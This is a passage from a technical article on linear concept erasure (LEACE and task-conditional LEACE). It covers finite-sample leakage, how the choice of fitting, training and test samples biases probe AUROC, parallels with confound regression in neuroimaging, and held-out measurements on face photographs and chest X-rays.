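| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.41 |

With 100 examples per dimension, the estimated covariance is close to the true covariance and the eraser works almost as designed. The ideal reader still reaches 0.56, because the excess over 0.5 shrinks only as √(d/n).

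In a simulation, He and colleagues tested a formula for part of the AUROC that a task loses through erasure. The formula assumes that the eraser makes the class means equal. On new Gaussian data, it was off by 0.003 on average with 40,000 examples in 64 dimensions (d/n = 0.0016). With about 31 examples per dimension, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029 because the class means were no longer close enough to equal. Putting the measured residual difference between the means into the formula cut the error to between 0.001 and 0.003.

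### When n is of the order of d

As n falls towards d, the sample covariance becomes badly distorted, even though each of its entries may be fairly accurate. If the true covariance is the identity, all its eigenvalues are 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, the sample covariance's eigenvalues spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². This range is 0.47 to 1.73 for d/n = 0.1, and 0.09 to 2.91 for d/n = 0.5. The average eigenvalue remains correct, but the average squared eigenvalue grows by exactly d/n for variables scaled to unit variance, according to a result in *Cross-trait prediction accuracy of high-dimensional ridge-type estimators in genome-wide association studies* (2019).

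Whitening divides by the square roots of these eigenvalues. A direction with a sample eigenvalue of 0.09 looks almost constant in the fitting sample, so LEACE treats it as nearly noise-free and gives it a large weight. In new data, that direction varies as much as any other.

The effect on the edit can be worked out for Gaussian classes. With the true covariance, LEACE is an orthogonal projection in whitened units, and it never lengthens a vector. With an estimated one, the reading along δ̂ picks up a spurious combination of the other d − 1 coordinates. The weights of this combination are regression coefficients whose true values are all zero, and their squared length is about d/(n − d). The largest stretch is therefore about

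√(1 + d/(n − d)) = 1/√(1 − d/n).

With d = 768 the factor is 1.04 for 10,000 examples, 2.1 for 1,000 and about 5 for 800.

LEACE chooses the reading that varies least on the fitting sample, so the reading's variance within each class is 1 − d/n times the true optimum there. On new data, the variance is 1/(1 − d/n) times the optimum. At d/n = 0.5, the variance on new data is four times the variance on the fitting sample. Someone who uses the fitting data to check how much the eraser disturbs the representations will underestimate the disturbance by about the same factor.

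An eraser that stretches activations can break a frozen model. When Belrose and colleagues first erased a concept at every layer, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a number. They traced this to LEACE's projection, which is oblique in the original units and can lengthen vectors even when the covariance is exact. SAL's orthogonal projection never caused the problem. They fixed it by taking a weighted average of the two matrices, with just enough weight on the orthogonal one to keep the total variance from growing. The average still erases exactly on the fitting sample because both matrices send δ̂ to zero. Sampling error in the covariance estimate adds to this stretch, and shrinkage of the estimate reduces it.

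### When d reaches n

When d is at least n − 1, some linear function of x reproduces all n labels exactly, barring coincidences such as duplicate points. R̂² is then 1, and ẑ(x) equals the true label for every fitting example. On these examples, the LEACE formula becomes x − δ̂(z − p), which is oracle LEACE. It moves all the positives by one vector and all the negatives by another.

This holds for the fitting sample only. For a new example, ẑ(x) is a poor guess at the label, and yet LEACE still divides it by an R̂² of 1, as it would a perfect prediction. In the last row of the table, with twice as many dimensions as examples, it removes a third of the shift. (Beyond d = n, the pseudoinverse makes the share and the stretch depend on the units of x. That row assumes that the within-class covariance really is a multiple of the identity.)

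The stretch peaks near d = n. When d exceeds n, it declines to about 1/√(1 − n/d), because many sets of weights then fit the labels exactly and the pseudoinverse gives the shortest. The leak keeps growing even as the stretch declines, so an eraser fitted on 400 examples in 768 dimensions can disturb new representations less than one fitted on 800 and still leave more of the concept in them.

Matching oracle LEACE has a side effect. EleutherAI warns that an edit that depends on the true label can make the concept easier for a nonlinear model to extract. Suppose a coordinate takes only whole-number values and its class means differ by 0.3. After oracle LEACE with balanced classes, the positives' values end in .85 and the negatives' in .15. No linear probe can use this difference, but a small neural network could. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on data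 edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

EleutherAI argues that ordinary LEACE cannot add information about Z to an example, because a function of x cannot contain more information about Z than x does. This holds only if the example's own label did not influence the function, which is true for new examples but not for those used to fit the eraser. When d exceeds n, the edit to each fitting example depends on that example's label, and a network trained on the erased fitting sample can learn to use this dependence.

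### Why a fixed ratio is not enough

The values in the table depend on d and n only through their ratio, so the leak stays the same if the labelled sample grows in proportion to the width of the model's representations. Moving from 768 to 4,096 dimensions, for example, requires 5.3 times as many labelled examples to keep the leak at the same level.

A theorem about a different method leads to the same conclusion. Sliced inverse regression estimates the few directions of x on which a response y depends. It sorts the examples by y, cuts them into slices and averages x within each slice. It then takes the leading eigenvectors of the covariance of these averages and multiplies them by the inverse of the sample covariance. If y is a binary label, the natural slices are the two classes. The eigenvector then lies along δ̂, the direction that LEACE deletes, and the estimated direction lies along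 Σ̂⁻¹δ̂, the direction along which LEACE measures how much to delete.

Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, proved that sliced inverse regression is consistent (its estimate converges to the true directions) if and only if d/n tends to zero. The two halves of the result rest on different assumptions. The proof of consistency assumes that x has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, that the eigenvalues of its covariance stay between two positive constants, and that the signal does not fade as d grows. It also requires conditions on how the average of x varies with y, and assumes that the average of x given its projections onto the relevant directions is linear in those projections. Gaussian classes with a common covariance satisfy this last condition.

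To show inconsistency, Lin and colleagues assumed that x is standard normal and that y depends on x only through a single direction. If d/n then tends to a positive limit, the expected angle between the estimated and true directions stays above a positive constant. They illustrated this with 200 examples and ten slices, and the angle grew steadily as d/n increased from 0.01 to 4.

The estimator in this second half uses only the slice averages. It fails even though the true covariance is the identity and needs no whitening, so errors in the means are enough to cause the failure. This agrees with the two-class formula sin²θ ≈ τ/(‖δ‖² + τ). The simulation by Jin and colleagues has the same single-direction form. The theorem concerns the limit of many slices, so the formula is more direct evidence for a binary label.

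### Effective dimension

Neural network activations seldom vary equally in all directions, so the d in these formulas may overstate the problem. The amount of overstatement depends on the predictor used on the erased data.

If the representations lie exactly in a subspace with r dimensions, r replaces d everywhere. More often they are "approximately low-rank" (Feucht, 2026, *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*), meaning that some directions have so little variance that it is practically zero. An ideal linear reader rescales each direction by its true variance, so a class difference of half a standard deviation is equally useful whether the standard deviation is 10 or 0.001. For this reader, every direction with nonzero variance therefore counts in full toward the dimension.

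A reader that does not whiten is less sensitive. *Cross-trait prediction accuracy* analyses an estimator that geneticists use to predict traits from genetic variants. It weights each variant by its own covariance with the trait and ignores correlations between variants, and for a binary trait these weights are proportional to δ̂. The ratio d/n enters its accuracy divided by the average squared eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, for variables with unit variance. That amounts to replacing d with

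d_eff = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²),

which equals d when all eigenvalues are equal and is smaller otherwise. Correlation also costs this estimator some accuracy in another way, because it ignores structure that a whitening method would use.

The same quantity appears in erasure. Suppose mean projection has removed a strong concept, and a probe scores new examples along the mean difference of its own m training examples, without whitening. When all directions had equal variance, the probe's squared separation was τm/(n + m). With unequal variances, the formula still holds approximately if d_eff replaces d in τ. For example, if the variances of 768 dimensions fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, d_eff is about 32. With balanced classes and 1,000 examples each for the eraser and the probe, the probe's AUROC is then about 0.57, compared with 0.81 for equal variances. An ideal reader would reach 0.89 in both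 cases. A low score from such a probe may therefore reflect the unequal variances more than the quality of the erasure.

### Effective sample size

In d/n, the n can be more misleading than the d, because dependent examples carry less information than independent ones. Repeated photographs of one person showed this, and tokens in a text are a more extreme case. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on 2²² tokens, about 4.2 million, for their experiments on language models. LLaMA-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so there are 1,024 tokens per dimension, and the reference AUROC for a strong, balanced concept would be 0.52.

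Now suppose the concept is a property of the whole document, such as the author's gender, and the tokens come from 2,048 documents of 2,048 tokens each. All tokens in a document then share a label, a topic and a style. If two tokens from one document have correlation c in a typical whitened coordinate, the squared error of a class mean grows by a factor of 1 + 2,047c. When c is 0.05, this factor is about 103, so the 4.2 million tokens are equivalent to about 41,000 independent ones. The effective d/n is then 0.1, and the reference AUROC is 0.67. If all tokens in a document had the same representation, the effective sample size would be 2,048, half the number of dimensions.

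The relevant value of c is its average over coordinates. Within a document, correlation will be high along directions that encode the topic and low along directions that encode a token's grammatical role. Part of speech, the concept in the experiment, varies from word to word, so much of what a document's tokens share cancels, as it does for smiling in the photographs. The raw token count is therefore far less misleading for part of speech than it would be for authorship.

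In-sample R² does not show this problem. Tokens within a document differ from one another, so the regression does not reproduce the labels exactly even when there are fewer documents than dimensions. The standard correction for overfitting, which multiplies the unexplained variance by n/(n − d), has little effect when n is the number of tokens. It is safer to count the units that were sampled independently. He and colleagues do this for the confidence intervals on their image results by resampling whole people or patients rather than single images.

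## How the data split decides what a probe can show

The same leak can produce an AUROC well above 0.5, exactly 0.5 or far below it, depending on which labelled examples the analyst uses to fit the eraser, train the probe and test the probe. The comparisons in this section all use the same eraser, with 768 dimensions, balanced classes, a strong concept and 10,000 fitting examples. Its τ is 0.31, and an ideal linear reader would reach an AUROC of 0.65 on new data.

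### One sample for all three jobs

If the same examples are used to fit the eraser, train the probe and test it, as in the script from EleutherAI's package, a linear probe scores 0.5 by construction. He and colleagues write that, as an audit, this result "provides no evidence about leakage on new data".

### A shared training sample and a fresh test sample

Testing the probe on fresh examples reveals nothing if its training data stay the same, because the probe has learned nothing from them that could succeed or fail on fresh data. In most of machine learning, such a test would expose overfitting.

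The proof starts from linear guardedness, which holds exactly on the erased fitting sample. This means that no linear score wᵀx′ + b has a lower average loss there than the best constant score. The logistic loss is also strictly convex (its graph has no straight stretches), so any linear score that varies within a class has a higher average loss than the best constant. The lowest loss therefore requires the same score for every fitting example.

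Setting w = 0 achieves this minimum. If training also penalizes large weights, as it often does, w = 0 is the only optimum, because any other w increases the penalty without reducing the loss. The probe then gives every new example the score b, so its AUROC is 0.5 on any test set, however large the population leak.

Without a penalty, other weights can also give a constant score on the fitting sample. If the sample covariance is invertible, these are the multiples of h, the weights of the reading that LEACE subtracts. Substituting LEACE's formula gives hᵀr(x) = hᵀμ for every x, so these scores are constant on new data too. If there are more dimensions than examples, an unpenalised probe can also put weight on directions in which the fitting sample does not vary, but the labels do not determine which ones.

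Changing the type of linear probe does not help. Least squares and a linear support vector machine with its usual penalty also return zero weights. So does linear discriminant analysis, because it multiplies the difference between the class means by a matrix, and that difference is zero. Reweighting the classes does not help either, because their means stay equal.

In the six-point example, the score −x₁ + 2x₂ would reveal the leak on new data, but training a probe on the six erased points does not favor that score over any other. The probe's AUROC would stay at 0.5 even with a million new test points.

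Training the probe on only part of the eraser's fitting sample, such as a random half, does not help it detect the leak. If ξ_half is the sampling error in that half's mean difference, the half's mean difference after erasure is A(δ + ξ_half) = A(ξ_half − ξ), while that of new data is −Aξ. The half's deviation from the full sample, ξ_half − ξ, is uncorrelated with the full sample's error, ξ. The probe therefore learns a direction unrelated to the leak and, for Gaussian data, scores 0.5 on average on new data.

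In practice, a numerical solver stops with weights that are tiny but not zero. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even weights of 10⁻⁹ can produce a value other than 0.5. Before interpreting such a value, it helps to check the size of the weights or how much the loss improves over a constant score.

The proof guarantees that a linear probe scores at chance under this protocol, so that result is uninformative. The proof does not cover nonlinear probes. A neural network trained on the erased fitting sample can learn a difference in variance between the classes and use it to classify new data, so a nonlinear probe that scores above chance is evidence of nonlinear leakage.

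### Three disjoint samples

To detect the linear leak, the probe must train on examples that were not used to fit the eraser, and the test sample must be separate from both sets. The probe's training data and the test data then come from the same erased population, whose class means differ by −Aξ, so what the probe learns also applies to the test data. For the example eraser, a probe trained on 10,000 new examples has an expected AUROC of about 0.61, compared with 0.55 for one trained on 1,000.

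The test sample adds uncertainty. With 500 examples of each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018, so a probe with an expected score of 0.55 would usually stand out from chance, but one with an expected score of 0.52 usually would not. A high score can therefore establish a leak, but a score near chance rules out only leaks that this probe and test sample could have detected.

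Splitting scarce labels three ways also means testing an eraser fitted on only a third of them, which has three times the τ of one fitted on all of them. Rotating the thirds through the three roles uses every label, but the average score still describes an eraser fitted on the smaller sample. Refitting the eraser on all the labels leaves none to test it with. The best available estimate of its leak then comes from the measured leak and the formulas. For a strong concept, tripling the fitting sample cuts the squared residual to about a third.

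### Fitting the eraser on everything before cross-validation

In cross-validation, an analyst divides the data into folds, trains a probe on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has served as the test fold. If the analyst takes the shortcut of fitting the eraser once on all the data and then cross-validating the probe on the erased representations, each probe's test examples will have helped to fit the eraser, even though the probe did not train on them.

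Let D_train and D_test be the erased mean differences in the training folds and the test fold, and suppose that every fold has the same class balance. The overall mean difference is the average of the two, weighted by size, and the eraser has made it zero:

(n_train D_train + n_test D_test)/n = 0,

so

D_train = −(n_test/n_train) D_test.

With five folds, D_train is −1/4 of D_test. Any class difference in the training folds comes with an opposite and larger difference in the test fold. If the probe scores examples along D_train, the average score of the test positives minus that of the test negatives is

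D_trainᵀD_test = −‖D_test‖²/4.

This is negative in every fold unless D_test is zero. Linear discriminant analysis also gives a negative value, because it only inserts an inverse covariance matrix, which is positive definite, between the two vectors.

The six erased points show this effect when they are divided into three folds, each holding the negative and the positive from the same position in their class's list. In the first fold, the positive minus the negative is (−0.4, 0.8). In the other four points, the class means differ by (0.2, −0.4), which is −1/2 of that and matches the formula for three folds. A probe that scores points along (0.2, −0.4) gives the held-out positive 1.0 and the held-out negative 1.4, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The same happens in the other two folds, so the AUROC is 0 in all three.

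The size of the bias follows from the sampling errors. If ξ_test is the error in the test fold's own mean difference, then D_test = A(ξ_test − ξ). With five folds, each of its d − 1 coordinates has variance 5/(n p(1−p)) − 1/(n p(1−p)) in whitened units, which adds up to a squared length of about 4τ. The test classes therefore lie about 2√τ standard deviations apart in the wrong direction, and

AUROC ≈ Φ(−√(2τ)).

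For the example eraser, this score is 0.22. It would be 0.40 with 100,000 examples and 0.01 with 1,000. With k folds, the 2τ under the root becomes (k−1)τ/2, so more folds lower the score further. With ten folds, the example eraser would score 0.12.

The true mean difference δ does not appear in this formula, so representations that never contained the concept would give the same score. A score of 0.22 therefore does not mean that the erasure was exceptionally thorough, and reversing the ranking to get 0.78 does not reveal a leak on new data.

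Refitting the eraser inside each set of training folds removes the negative bias. But if the probe trains on those same folds, the procedure is again the shared-sample protocol, and the score moves from 0.22 to 0.5, which is equally uninformative. The training folds need to be split, with one part used to fit the eraser and another to train the probe.

Pooling scores from different folds can also distort the AUROC. Suppose the probe gives every example a constant score equal to the share of positives in its training data, and each test fold is a single example from a balanced dataset. That share is slightly lower when the held-out example is positive than when it is negative, so every positive scores below every negative. The pooled AUROC is exactly 0, although no probe has learned anything. He and colleagues avoid this by calculating AUROC within each fold and averaging the results.

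The table gives the expected scores for the example eraser. In the row with three samples, the probe trains on 10,000 examples.

| Eraser fitted on | Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC | What the score can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Sample 1 | Sample 1 | 0.50 | Whether the code implements the formula | Any leak on new data |
| Sample 1 | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | 0.50 | Leakage to nonlinear probes only | A linear leak of any size |
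| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | 0.61 | A leak that this probe can find | That there is no leak |
| All five folds | Four folds | Fifth fold | 0.22 | That the test fold influenced the eraser | The leak on new data |
| Four folds | The same four | Fifth fold | 0.50 | Leakage to nonlinear probes only | A linear leak of any size |

### Below-chance scores in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers encountered the negative bias several years before LEACE. They often want to predict one variable, the target, from brain scans without relying on another, the confound. In confound regression, they fit each feature of the scan as a linear function of the confound and subtract the fitted part. Oracle LEACE uses the same arithmetic. *LEACE* shows that its output is the residual from a least-squares regression of X on Z, plus a constant.

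These researchers remove one variable and predict another, whereas an erasure audit tests whether the removed variable itself can still be predicted. If the target and confound have correlation r, regressing the confound out of the whole dataset produces a weaker form of the same bias. For features that contain no signal, the expected value of D_trainᵀD_test is about −r²τ instead of −τ.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men while removing brain size as a confound. Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when measured from grey matter and at 0.65 from white matter. They used a linear support vector machine with ten-fold cross-validation and measured performance by F1 score, where chance was 0.5. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8.

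Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation produced scores significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and in some of the grey-matter ones. Estimating the regression on the training folds only and applying it to the test fold produced scores significantly above chance in every analysis.

Snoek and colleagues then simulated features with no relation to the target. When they regressed out the confound on the whole dataset, accuracy fell further below 50% as they increased the number of features or the correlation between target and confound. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, accuracy was 0%. When they did the regression within the folds, accuracy stayed at chance throughout.

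The case of perfect correlation matches an erasure audit, because the target and the removed variable carry the same information. The fold-wise result of 50% was correct in that case, since the simulated features contained no signal. But the classifier would also have scored 50% if there had been a large leak, because it trained on the data used to fit the regression. Fold-wise regression is a sound way to predict one variable after removing another, but it does not test whether the removed variable is gone.

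More et al. (2020), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, reached a similar conclusion about the two procedures. They predicted sex from resting-state scans while removing brain size and age, and compared eight combinations of confound regression and feature scaling. Both forms of regression reduced performance, but the cross-validated form gave estimates closer to out-of-sample performance.

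*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) reports less consistent results. In a simulation with 100 examples and 100 features, the target was linked to the features both directly and through the confound. Removing the confound from the training and test data jointly destroyed the prediction, although the direct link should have survived. Estimating the removal on the training data alone preserved the link. On real scans, however, joint removal had little effect. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predictions, in years for age and in points for fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The last column gives the error of the training-only version with shuffled target values.

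| Target and removed variable | People | No removal | Joint removal | Training data only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, removing head motion (CamCAN) | 626 | 6.17 | 6.76 | 9.30 | 15.79 |
| Fluid intelligence, removing age (CamCAN) | 608 | 4.10 | 4.08 | 5.59 | 6.04 |
| Age, removing head motion (UK Biobank) | 9,302 | 4.82 | 4.95 | 8.23 | 7.12 |

In the UK Biobank row, the version that does worse than chance is the one that keeps the test data separate, so the negative link between folds cannot be the cause. Chyzhyk and colleagues attribute the result to removing variance that age shares with motion. This explanation is incomplete, because joint removal takes out the same variance and its error was only 4.95. With a single confound and more than 7,000 people in the training data, the two versions should also estimate nearly identical coefficients. The cause remains unclear, so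 a below-chance score does not prove that the test data influenced the removal step.

Any balance imposed on a whole dataset can be lost when the data are split into folds. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 on every first trial and 20 on every second, so it depends only on the order, and both conditions average 15. If one run with B first is held out, B exceeds A by 3.3 on average in the other three runs but falls short of A by 10 in the held-out run. The difference reverses in this way whichever run is held out, so the classifier gets every trial wrong. Holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, brings accuracy back to the chance level of 50%.

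Görgen and colleagues recommend running the complete analysis on artificial data for which the right answer is known. For erasure, one such check is to assign random labels and repeat everything from fitting the eraser onwards. If the eraser is fitted on all the folds, the probe will then score below 0.5, which reveals the bias. This check does not expose the problem with the shared-sample protocol, where the probe scores 0.5 on random labels, as it should. That protocol needs a positive control, a case with a known leak, which the analyst can create by fitting an eraser on far too few examples, such as 200 in 768 dimensions. If the probe still scores 0.5 on a concept that was easy to predict before erasure, the protocol cannot detect leaks.

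### Splitting by person, patient, document or template

Three samples that share no examples can still be dependent. If an analyst splits CelebA's photographs at random, most of the people pictured will appear in all three samples.

If an attribute stays the same across a person's photographs, and each person has 20 photographs with a correlation of 0.5 between them, as in the earlier calculation, then about 95% of the squared error in a class mean comes from which people are in the sample, and 5% from which of their photographs are. When the eraser's fitting sample, the probe's training data and the test data contain the same people, the part due to people is the same in all three, and the eraser cancels it in each. A linear probe therefore finds only about 5% of the squared residual that photographs of new people would contain.

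For text, the figure can be even lower. In the earlier example with 2,048 documents, about 99% of the squared error comes from the choice of documents, so a random split of the tokens would hide nearly all of the error.

The direction of the error depends on which samples share people. If the eraser's sample shares people with the probe's training or test sample, a linear probe scores too low, because the eraser was fitted to those people. If the probe's training and test samples share people who are absent from the eraser's sample, the probe scores too high, because it can learn chance features of the people in each class that recur in the test sample. A nonlinear probe can also learn to recognise individuals and predict the attribute from their identity, which can inflate its score even when all three samples share people.

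The solution is to assign each whole group to only one of the three jobs. He and colleagues split their face photographs by person and their X-rays by patient. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend the same for repeated measurements of one participant, and for data from several sites they suggest testing on sites absent from the training data. If a study pairs each patient with a matched control, the pair should stay together, because separating such pairs is one of the ways Görgen and colleagues list in which a split can undo a balanced design.

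Researchers who study language models often generate sentences from templates, for example by putting different names and occupations into a fixed sentence. Ten thousand sentences from 20 templates contain only 20 sentence patterns, and a random split puts every pattern in every sample. Testing whether an eraser works on new wordings requires templates that were used to fit neither the eraser nor the probe. If the same names occur in every template, samples split by template still share names. Holding out both names and templates removes this overlap, but it requires discarding the many sentences that combine a name from one sample with a template from another.

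### Data for choosing and data for the final test

Many audits also use data for a fourth job, selection. An auditor may try several erasers, layers or settings and keep the one with the lowest probe score, or repeat an erasure step until the score falls below a threshold. The final result must come from examples that were not used to make these choices.

Suppose ten versions of an eraser all have a true probe AUROC of 0.55, and the analyst measures each with a standard error of 0.018 and chooses the one with the lowest score. If the errors are independent, that score will average about 0.52. The chosen version is no better than the others, but its measured leak, the AUROC above 0.5, will average less than half the true leak. Testing all ten on the same sample makes the errors correlated, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. A stopping threshold has a similar effect, because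 the procedure is more likely to stop after a score that is too low by chance.

The eraser's own fitting sample cannot guide the choice either, because the rule would stop after one step whatever leak remained.

Choosing the probe creates the opposite bias, because an auditor who trains several probes and reports the highest test score will overstate the leak. A full audit therefore needs a validation sample for choosing the eraser, another for choosing the probe, and a test sample that nobody uses until both choices are final. An eraser revised in response to the result needs a new test sample.

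### Matching the split to the claim

The right protocol depends on which data the claim covers. For example, a hospital may publish a fixed set of embeddings, apply its eraser to future patients' embeddings, or give the eraser to another hospital.

If the hospital publishes a fixed set of embeddings and fits the eraser on exactly that set, the in-sample guarantee applies, even to a linear probe that a recipient trains on outside data. To test this case, an evaluator trains a probe on separate data and applies it to the published embeddings. He and colleagues include this kind of comparison for their X-rays, alongside their main test on new patients.

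The guarantee is weaker if the recipient already knows some of the labels in the release. Exact erasure makes the sample cross-covariance zero, so the published embeddings x′ᵢ and their labels zᵢ satisfy

Σᵢ zᵢ(x′ᵢ − x̄′) = 0,

where x̄′ is the mean of the embeddings. These are d − 1 independent equations in the labels. A recipient who knows that the eraser was exact on the release, and who has the labels of all but d − 1 or fewer of the records, can generally solve for the rest. With 768 dimensions, that is up to 767 people. The method works even if the original embeddings contained no trace of the concept, because the labels entered the release through the eraser.

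When more labels are unknown, the recipient can still use the negative link between the folds. Someone who knows 80% of the labels in a release of 10,000 records can train a probe on those records and reverse its ranking of the others. In the running example, this turns the score of 0.22 into 0.78, above the ideal linear reader's 0.65 on new data, and the reversed score measures a real disclosure. The hospital can prevent this attack by fitting the eraser on separate people whose records stay private, but it then loses the guarantee that erasure is exact on the released records.

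A claim about new examples from the same source, such as future patients of the same hospital, needs three samples with no patient in more than one. The probe's training sample should be about as large as one a plausible attacker could obtain, because a probe trained on 1,000 records is weak evidence of what an attacker with 100,000 could recover.

**A new source.** Another hospital may have different scanners, patients and treatment habits, so its mean difference δ_new may not equal δ. The residual there is

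Aδ_new = A(δ_new − δ) − Aξ.

A larger fitting sample shrinks the second term but not the first, so a good result at the original hospital is little evidence of a good result at the new one. Measuring the sum requires labelled data from the new hospital. The auditor also has to choose which hospital's data to train the probe on. A probe trained on the original hospital's data represents an attacker who has labels only from there, and it can miss a difference that exists only at the new hospital. Training on part of the new hospital's data instead represents an attacker with local labels. More and colleagues tested four confound-removal procedures on data with a different distribution and found mixed results.

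In the brain-imaging study *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) regressed response speed out of the scans, then predicted from them whether people would act out of habit. Before any analysis, they divided 144 healthy participants into 108 for developing the classifier and 36 for a final test. They tested it separately on new data from the same population (the 36 healthy participants) and from a different one (55 psychiatric patients). The AUROC was 0.67 for the healthy group and 0.74 for the patients. With 36 people the standard error is about 0.1, so the study does not establish that the classifier works better on patients. These scores measure how well the classifier predicts habits, not whether response speed was still present in the corrected scans. Testing that would have required a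 second probe, trained to predict response speed on participants who had not helped to fit the regression.

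## What held-out measurements have found

He and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of in-sample and held-out erasure, using the CelebA face photographs and 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They divided the people in each dataset into five folds. For each test fold, they split the remaining people 80/20, fitted the eraser on the larger part and trained attackers (probes that stand in for someone trying to recover the concept) on the smaller one, so the three samples were disjoint. They held back a tenth of each part for validation. Every embedding has 768 dimensions. They computed the erasers in double precision, so rounding error of the kind Sharma and Khattar found is unlikely to explain the results.

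### Three scores for the same faces

For the faces, He and colleagues developed their hypotheses on a fifth of the people and set aside the other 8,142 people, with 161,840 photographs, until the main experiment. They embedded the photographs with four general-purpose image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and studied 85 attribute pairs. Each pair has a task attribute that should still be predictable from the embeddings, such as smiling, and an attribute to remove, such as high cheekbones. The table gives the scores after LEACE, averaged over the pairs, with ranges across the four encoders.

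| Attacker | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The eraser's fitting sample | The same sample | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear | Other people | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network | Other people | New people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first gap, from 0.5 to about 0.55, is estimation error. If the population class means were equal, a linear attacker trained on other people would fit only noise and average 0.5 on new people, so the excess must come from the residual mean difference.

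The second gap, from about 0.55 to almost 0.9, comes mostly from nonlinear information, which more fitting data would not remove. On these photographs, finite-sample leakage is real but small, and leakage to neural networks is a much larger problem.

Neither LEACE nor the attackers in the table use the task attribute, so two pairs with the same removed attribute test the same eraser. All 85 pairs come from a pool of 34 attributes, so they provide at most 34 separate measurements.

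### Comparing the faces with the predicted leak

Successive splits of 80%, 80% and 90% left about 93,200 of the 161,840 photographs for fitting the eraser. The attackers trained on about 23,300. For an attribute present in half the photographs, τ = 767/(93,200 × 0.25), or 0.033, and the reference AUROC Φ(√(τ/2)) is 0.55. He and colleagues allowed attributes with a positive rate as low as 5%, for which τ is 0.17 and the reference AUROC is 0.62.

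The measured 0.538–0.554 is close to the reference for a balanced attribute, but partly by coincidence. The reference assumes an ideal linear reader. An attacker with a quarter of the eraser's data should reach only 0.52 for a balanced attribute and 0.55 for one with 5% prevalence. The pairs mix common and rare attributes, so the predicted average lies between these values, and the measured average is near the top of that range.

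Repeated photographs of the same people could explain the difference, since the 93,200 photographs show only about 4,700 people. If the repetition cut the effective size of both samples to a third, the attacker's predicted score for a balanced attribute would rise from 0.52 to 0.54. He et al. did not measure this effect, and the formula's other assumptions (Gaussian classes with equal covariance) are also only approximate here. The data therefore support only the predicted order of magnitude.

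### Erasing within each diagnosis

The X-rays are a harder test because the fitting sample is smaller and the concept, the presence of a chest tube, is closely tied to the task of detecting a collapsed lung. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with these tubes, so a tube appears in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung but only 1% of the others.

This association limits what LEACE can achieve even with perfect estimates. Let q be the share of images with a collapsed lung. Write c₁ and c₀ for the cross-covariance between the embedding and the tube label among images with and without a collapsed lung, m₁ and m₀ for the mean embeddings of these two groups, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ for the share of each group that has a tube. The overall cross-covariance is then

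Cov(X, Z) = (1−q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1−q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The same identity holds for the erased embeddings. LEACE makes the left side zero, but not each term on the right. If the erased embeddings still have different means for the two diagnoses, the last term is not zero, and the first two must cancel it. At least one diagnosis group therefore still contains some linear information about the tube.

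Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), He and colleagues' variant for erasing within each diagnosis, sets c₀ and c₁ to zero separately. It whitens both vectors using the covariance of all the images together and removes their span, which has at most two dimensions. It leaves the last term because a recipient who is allowed to learn the diagnosis can already use it to infer something about the tube. The result is a single affine map, which the hospital can apply without knowing a new patient's diagnosis. The earlier method in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* fits a separate LEACE projector for each task label and has to predict the label to choose between them.

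The drawback of TC-LEACE is that it estimates one direction per group, and a group may have few images. Only 170 images in the dataset show a tube without a collapsed lung, and each eraser's fitting sample includes about 98 of them. LEACE estimates only one direction and can use all of the tube images, about 820, to do so.

### Fitting the eraser on the data it will edit

After the main experiment, He and colleagues ran a comparison that separates estimation error from the leakage built into LEACE's target. The main experiment applied the eraser to new patients. For the comparison, they fitted the eraser on all the embeddings to be released, including the test fold, but still not on the attacker's training data, and repeated the linear attack. This attacker also receives the diagnosis, and the table gives its AUROC within each diagnosis group. RAD-DINO is an encoder trained on chest X-rays,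 and BiomedCLIP is trained on biomedical images and text.

| Group and encoder | LEACE, new patients | LEACE, fitted on release | TC-LEACE, new patients | TC-LEACE, fitted on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung, RAD-DINO | 0.608 | 0.564 | 0.651 | 0.502 |
| No collapsed lung, DINOv2 | 0.619 | 0.576 | 0.666 | 0.539 |
| No collapsed lung, BiomedCLIP | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.635 | 0.497 |
| Collapsed lung, RAD-DINO | 0.604 | 0.530 | 0.594 | 0.483 |
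| Collapsed lung, DINOv2 | 0.596 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.507 |
| Collapsed lung, BiomedCLIP | 0.576 | 0.526 | 0.575 | 0.496 |

With TC-LEACE, the leak within each group largely disappears when the fitting sample includes the released embeddings. In the group without a collapsed lung, RAD-DINO's score falls from 0.651 to 0.502.

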